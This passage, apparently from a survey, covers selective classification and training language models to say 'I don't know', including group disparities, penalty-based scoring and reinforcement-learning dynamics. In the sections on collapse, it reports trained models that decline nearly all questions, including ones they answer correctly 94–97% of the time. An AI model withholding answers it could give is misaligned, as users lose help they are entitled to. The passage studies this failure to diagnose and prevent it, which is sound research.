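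Jones and colleagues split each dataset into groups by label and shortcut, such as patients with fluid and no device. They trained ordinary networks, put a threshold on the softmax confidence, and drew a curve for each group. As the classifiers abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage fared differently:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage falls |
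|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

On MultiNLI, cutting the average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

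Some of this would happen under any method that removes more errors than correct answers. Jones and colleagues therefore compared each classifier with a reference that has the same number of right and wrong answers at every threshold but distributes them randomly across the groups. The classifiers did substantially worse than this reference on the worst groups.

The explanation is how confident the classifier is when it is wrong. Suppose confidence is given a minus sign when the answer is wrong, and follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of two groups. In the first group the mean is 1.5, so 93% of answers are right. This rises to 99% if the classifier answers only when its confidence is at least 1. In the second group the mean is −0.5, and 31% of answers are right. The same threshold lowers this to 18%, because the classifier keeps a larger share of its wrong answers than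 of its right ones. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and decreases it otherwise. They also proved that when the two groups' curves have the same shape, as here, the worse group never does better than under the random reference.

This suggests closing the gap before adding a threshold. Jones and colleagues trained networks with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. Abstaining then raised the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Group DRO requires group labels for the training examples but not for new inputs.

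### Fixing abstention rates by group

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust an already trained two-class classifier. The user sets the coverage for each group, and the classifier must also satisfy demographic parity, which means that the share of positive predictions among the cases it answers is the same in every group. The classifier should minimise its selective risk under these two constraints. The optimal rule abstains on a band of posteriors, as Chow's does, but the band's position and width depend on the group. Their method finds the bands by linear programming on unlabelled data.

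With 10,000 unlabelled people from each of two groups, each group's abstention rate is within 2.4 percentage points of its target with 95% probability, however bad the original classifier is. The corresponding bound for the shares of positive predictions is 34 points at 80% coverage, a weak guarantee. The method did much better than this bound in experiments on US census income data and German credit records, with sex as the group. On the census data, a moderate abstention rate was enough to match or exceed the original classifier's accuracy while satisfying parity. On the credit records, abstaining on 1% of people kept the accuracy and made the predictions much fairer by this measure, though the results varied more because there were only 1,000 records.

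This method addresses a different disparity from the one Jones and colleagues measured, because equal shares of positive predictions do not imply equal accuracy. It also requires each person's group as an input. Parity suits loans better than medicine. Suppose 10 of 100 patients in one group are ill and 30 of 100 in another, and a perfect classifier must classify 80 patients in each group. It can satisfy parity without error by diagnosing 10 patients in each group as ill and 70 as healthy, but it then has to withhold a diagnosis from 20 of the 30 ill patients in the second group. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes the people who take over these cases will decide them accurately and fairly.

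## Do language models learn to say "I don't know" when errors are penalised?

A language model can reply "I don't know" to a question, and this reply serves as its label K+1. The model has no fixed list of K classes, so what matters is q, the probability that the answer it would give is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering then has an expected reward of

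q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive only if q is above λ/(1 + λ), so the best policy is Chow's rule with an abstention cost of c = 1/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Abstention cost c | Answer if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and "I don't know" 0, adding λ to every reward and dividing by 1 + λ changes them to 1, 0 and λ/(1 + λ). *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives a fixed reward of this kind to a model that abandons a question partway through its reasoning.

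### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

A test that counts only right answers has λ = 0, so any guess is at least as good as abstaining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests are a main reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

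Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained on a large body of text will make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", they argue, but developers tune their models to do well on tests that give no credit for that answer. A model that gives it when uncertain scores lower on these tests than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing falsehoods.

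They propose keeping these benchmarks but stating a confidence target t in each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. They want the target in the question because no single model can be best for every penalty without being told which one applies. They give 2 as the penalty for a target of 0.75, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two-thirds.

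Some newer benchmarks penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from late 2025, deducts a point for each wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, infer from its results that at least 33 of the more than 36 public models tested had negative scores, so these models would have scored higher by declining every question. UtilityBench sets a separate penalty for each question. AbstentionBench, which has no penalty, includes questions that have no good answer, such as those with a false premise, and checks whether the model abstains on them and answers the rest. "I don't know" is the correct label for such questions, as K+1 is for inputs from outside the known classes.

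Stating a penalty for wrong answers doesn't by itself make a model cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested eleven leading models on questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question. Newer systems have since replaced the models tested, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

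### Training on groups of answers

The usual way to teach abstention is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each training question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

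Suppose λ = 3 and a group of eight contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is −1.25. Before the division, the advantages are 2.25 for a right answer, 1.25 for an abstention and −1.75 for a wrong answer, so training makes both right answers and abstentions more likely.

If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on training. Training rewards only sampled responses, so a model that never outputs "I don't know" never receives the reward for it, whatever λ is, and a model that always outputs it gets no signal about which questions it would have answered correctly.

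Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each penalty. Their first task was a logic puzzle in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty (λ = 0), Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything.

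On competition mathematics problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lowered the share of wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and the share of right answers by only about one percentage point. Raising it further to 10 lowered the share of wrong answers to 2.75%, but it also lowered the share of right answers by about 25 points, or seven right answers lost for each error avoided. The first abstentions therefore avoided more errors each than later ones, as Chow had found with character recognition. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff from changing the reward for abstaining instead of the penalty.

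Abstentions can also show which problems are worth more effort. When their most cautious model declined a problem, Mohamadi and colleagues passed it to a less cautious one, and so on. This method reached 90.0% accuracy on the mathematics problems, close to that of a majority vote over 16 answers, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem.

### Is the trained model better?

*TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with λ = 1. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated this training on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and compared it with their own method. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

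| Training | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| TruthRL (λ = 1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Which model is best depends on the penalty λ for an error. The model trained only on right answers scores highest when λ is below 0.5, KARL when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and TruthRL when it is between 1.5 and about 3. Above that, declining every question scores higher than any of the models. On three other sets of questions, KARL scores higher than TruthRL up to penalties of about 2.8, 3.4 and 9.

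In KARL, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Abstaining earns 1 if no answer in the group is right, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the other seven samples in a group of eight are all attempts, each with probability q of being right. The expected reward is 2q − 1 for answering and 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1 for abstaining, so abstaining is better only if q is below about 0.20. This threshold rises as more of the group abstains. The reward favours answering even when q is fairly low, which helps explain why KARL gives both more right answers and more wrong ones than TruthRL.

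Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep TruthRL's reward but add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's attempts that are right. This raises the advantage of abstaining when most attempts fail and lowers it when most succeed. The method strengthens the training signal but leaves the break-even point at 1/2, as it is with λ = 1.

TIAR was tested on AbstentionBench with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama and Qwen3. The main score was the F1 for abstaining on unanswerable questions. With Llama, TIAR had a higher F1 than TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to an even split, and each result comes from a single training run. The main table has one dataset for each of six categories. With Llama, TIAR has the best F1 on one of these datasets and ties for best on another. With Qwen3, it is best on two and ties for best on one. These results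 don't support the abstract's claim that TIAR has the best F1 in five of the six categories.

All these methods change the model that writes the answers. Another approach leaves that model unchanged and trains a second one to decide which answers to show, much like a separate rejector for a fixed classifier. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches with Qwen3-14B. Their baseline was the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was true, calibrated on 500 questions. They tested at confidence targets of 0.65 and 0.85, which had not appeared in training.

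On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, the trained selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among its answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. None of the reinforcement learning variants tested consistently beat the others. The comparison between the two approaches is uneven, because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and the reinforcement learning used only 504. On questions from a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector beat the baseline but still scored below a system that always abstains.

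### Why a model may stop answering

Some models trained with a penalty end up declining questions they could answer. Che and colleagues explain how this can happen in a model that first decides whether to answer and then writes the answer. Let a be the probability that it decides to answer, and let v be the log-odds of a, ln(a/(1 − a)), which starts at v₀. If the KL penalty has strength β, training pushes v by

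a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering, and the last is the KL penalty, which pulls the model back toward its starting point. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a = 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a = 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the KL penalty changes it much, so developers can't rely on the penalty to keep a model that used to answer from going silent.

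If the model had a separate v for each question, this would do little harm, because v would rise on questions the model usually gets right. But questions share the same network, so an update from one question also affects the others. Suppose λ = 4.5, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest. Answering has an expected reward of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second. If both halves have equal influence on a shared parameter, the expected loss on the second half outweighs the gain on the first, and the model becomes less willing to answer any question. Che and colleagues simulated this case with an internal signal that separated the two kinds of question well. The best policy would have answered 47% of questions, but the trained one answered none. The training curve can still appear to show improvement, because the average reward rises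 toward zero as the model answers fewer questions.

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that the reward signal from the hard questions had made the model abstain on the easy ones.

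A model with 7 billion parameters also stopped answering within ten steps. It answered almost no questions for about 6,000 more steps and then recovered on most of the easy ones, but this was a single run. In all these experiments the model had to choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse, so they do not show whether a model that can refuse in any wording would behave the same way.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes a separate problem. Suppose seven of eight samples are abstentions and the eighth is a wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. If the eighth sample were a right answer, its advantage would be +√7. When answers are this rare, training acts as if λ were 1 and the threshold 0.5. With λ = 4.5, it encourages the model to answer questions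 with q between 0.5 and 0.82, although the stated rule is to abstain on them. Skipping the division keeps the intended penalty but doesn't prevent a collapse into abstaining, since the runs that collapsed within ten steps didn't use it.

### Accuracy changes during training

Whether a fixed classifier abstains on one input doesn't affect its accuracy on others. A language model in training, however, gets better at the questions it attempts, so it gets less practice each time it abstains. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies the consequences.

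Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. At the start, the model answered 98% of held-out problems, and 70.1% of its answers to a sample of training problems were correct. At that accuracy, answering everything and declining everything earn the same average reward when the penalty λ is 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at four penalties on either side of this value, without dividing by the standard deviation.

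| Penalty, relative to 2.34 | λ | Accuracy needed to break even | Share answered after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 0.59 | 37% | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
| 0.8 times | 1.88 | 65% | 97% |
| 1.25 times | 2.93 | 75% | 94% |
| 4 times | 9.38 | 90% | 1% or less (two runs) |

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the model would at first have scored higher by declining every problem, but it kept answering because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps. Skipping hard problems doesn't fully explain this improvement, because accuracy also rose to 79% at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. At four times the break-even penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, and the model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

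Raising the penalty mostly moved the model from answering the whole set of problems to abstaining on it, and the model did not learn to apply Chow's rule to individual problems. Under this rule, at λ = 2.93, it should abstain on any problem it gets right less than 75% of the time. But it declined only 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, though training may have made some of these easier. At λ = 9.38, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts.

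To test whether improving accuracy can prevent a collapse, Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task in which a model with 3 billion parameters had to decide whether a conclusion followed from given rules. Answering that the conclusion followed earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof, so it was the safe option, like "I don't know" on GSM8K. Answering that it didn't follow earned a reward only if a program confirmed the model's supporting work. In a control version, the reward for this second answer was random, with the same average as at the start of training, so better work earned nothing extra. With the payoff set 5% below break-even, all four models with the real check recovered from an early decline, and all four in the control version collapsed. They did not repeat the control with abstention.

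The same reasoning fits Gao and colleagues' results with TruthRL's reward, under which answering breaks even at 50% accuracy. Before training, Llama was right on 41% of the Natural Questions it answered and Qwen2.5 on 34%. Training that rewarded only right answers raised Llama's accuracy to 56% but Qwen2.5's only to 37%. Under TruthRL's reward, Llama abstained on 54% of the questions and Qwen2.5 on 83%. A penalty of 1 can therefore be too high for a model that starts with low accuracy, even though this penalty is far below the one at which the GSM8K model collapsed.

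### Ways to prevent collapse

One remedy is to train the model without penalising errors at first, which Gao and colleagues do in two stages. They found that early in training, most of the groups that influence abstention contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, and all such groups push the model towards abstaining. In the first stage, they remove this push by training on part of the data with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. In the second stage, they use KARL's reward on all the data to turn the remaining errors into abstentions.

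Bottman and Oblomkov propose training with a generous payoff for attempts until the model is accurate enough to break even at the target payoff, then switching to that payoff. For abstention, this would mean starting with a low error penalty and raising it to λ only once accuracy exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They tested the schedule only on the logic task. After a generous phase, three runs at a payoff 8% below the original break-even point kept giving the honest verdict on at least 67% of the problems where that verdict was at stake. Models trained at that payoff from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, then ended between 20% and 47%.

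For models that search for information, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds. The reward for each question starts at 1 minus the model's estimated accuracy on it. The method then corrects this reward whenever the model abstains more or less often than those estimates imply.

Che and colleagues would remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence s, and the system replaces low-confidence answers with "I don't know" only after training is finished. Training uses the Brier score, based on the squared difference between s and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score, a method they call RLCR.

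The reward for correctness is essential. With weight w on correctness, the reward is

w × Y + 1 − (Y − s)²

The best report is s = q, and the expected reward is then wq + 1 − q(1 − q). If w = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time earns 0.79 and one that is right 10% of the time earns 0.91, so a model can earn more by becoming less accurate and reporting its lower accuracy. If w = 2, the same two models earn 1.39 and 1.11. For any w above 1, a more accurate model always earns more.

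A model that gives a useless answer with zero confidence gets a perfect Brier score. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) may show an example of this failure. A model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 99% of mathematics problems after training with a Brier or logarithmic score, but on fewer than 1% after training with three modified versions of these scores.

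With w = 2, Che and colleagues' smaller model improved its coverage from 47% to about 80% and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. They estimated its confidence from its internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could state its confidence reliably in words.

### One model for every confidence target

Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a model that adjusts its caution to the target in the question. Wu and colleagues tried to train one with GRPO, but its error rate hardly changed with the target. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on several stated penalties, and it also responded only weakly to them.

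*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces Wu and colleagues' failure to dividing by the standard deviation. Most groups in training contained only one or two different rewards. A group with one gives no signal, and in a group with two, the division removes the effect of the penalty's size. He and colleagues drop the division, but the penalty at a target of 0.9 is then nine times the reward for a right answer, and questions with high targets can dominate training. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where t is its target, and raise b gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0.9, this changes the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and −9 to 0.1 and −0.9, and the threshold stays the same.

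As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, He and colleagues' model with 4 billion parameters increased its abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, which is below the highest target of 0.9. They also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' RLCR, withholding RLCR's answers when the stated confidence was below the target. RLCR had the higher average score with 4 billion parameters, and He and colleagues' method had the higher score with 30 billion. RLCR's reported confidences were all multiples of 0.1, whereas He and colleagues' method responded to changes of 0.01 in the target.

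Both methods did poorly on the hardest factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, He and colleagues' larger model got 8% right when it had to answer every question. Its score averaged −0.13 over the ten targets, better than RLCR's −0.31 but worse than the zero it would have scored by declining every question.
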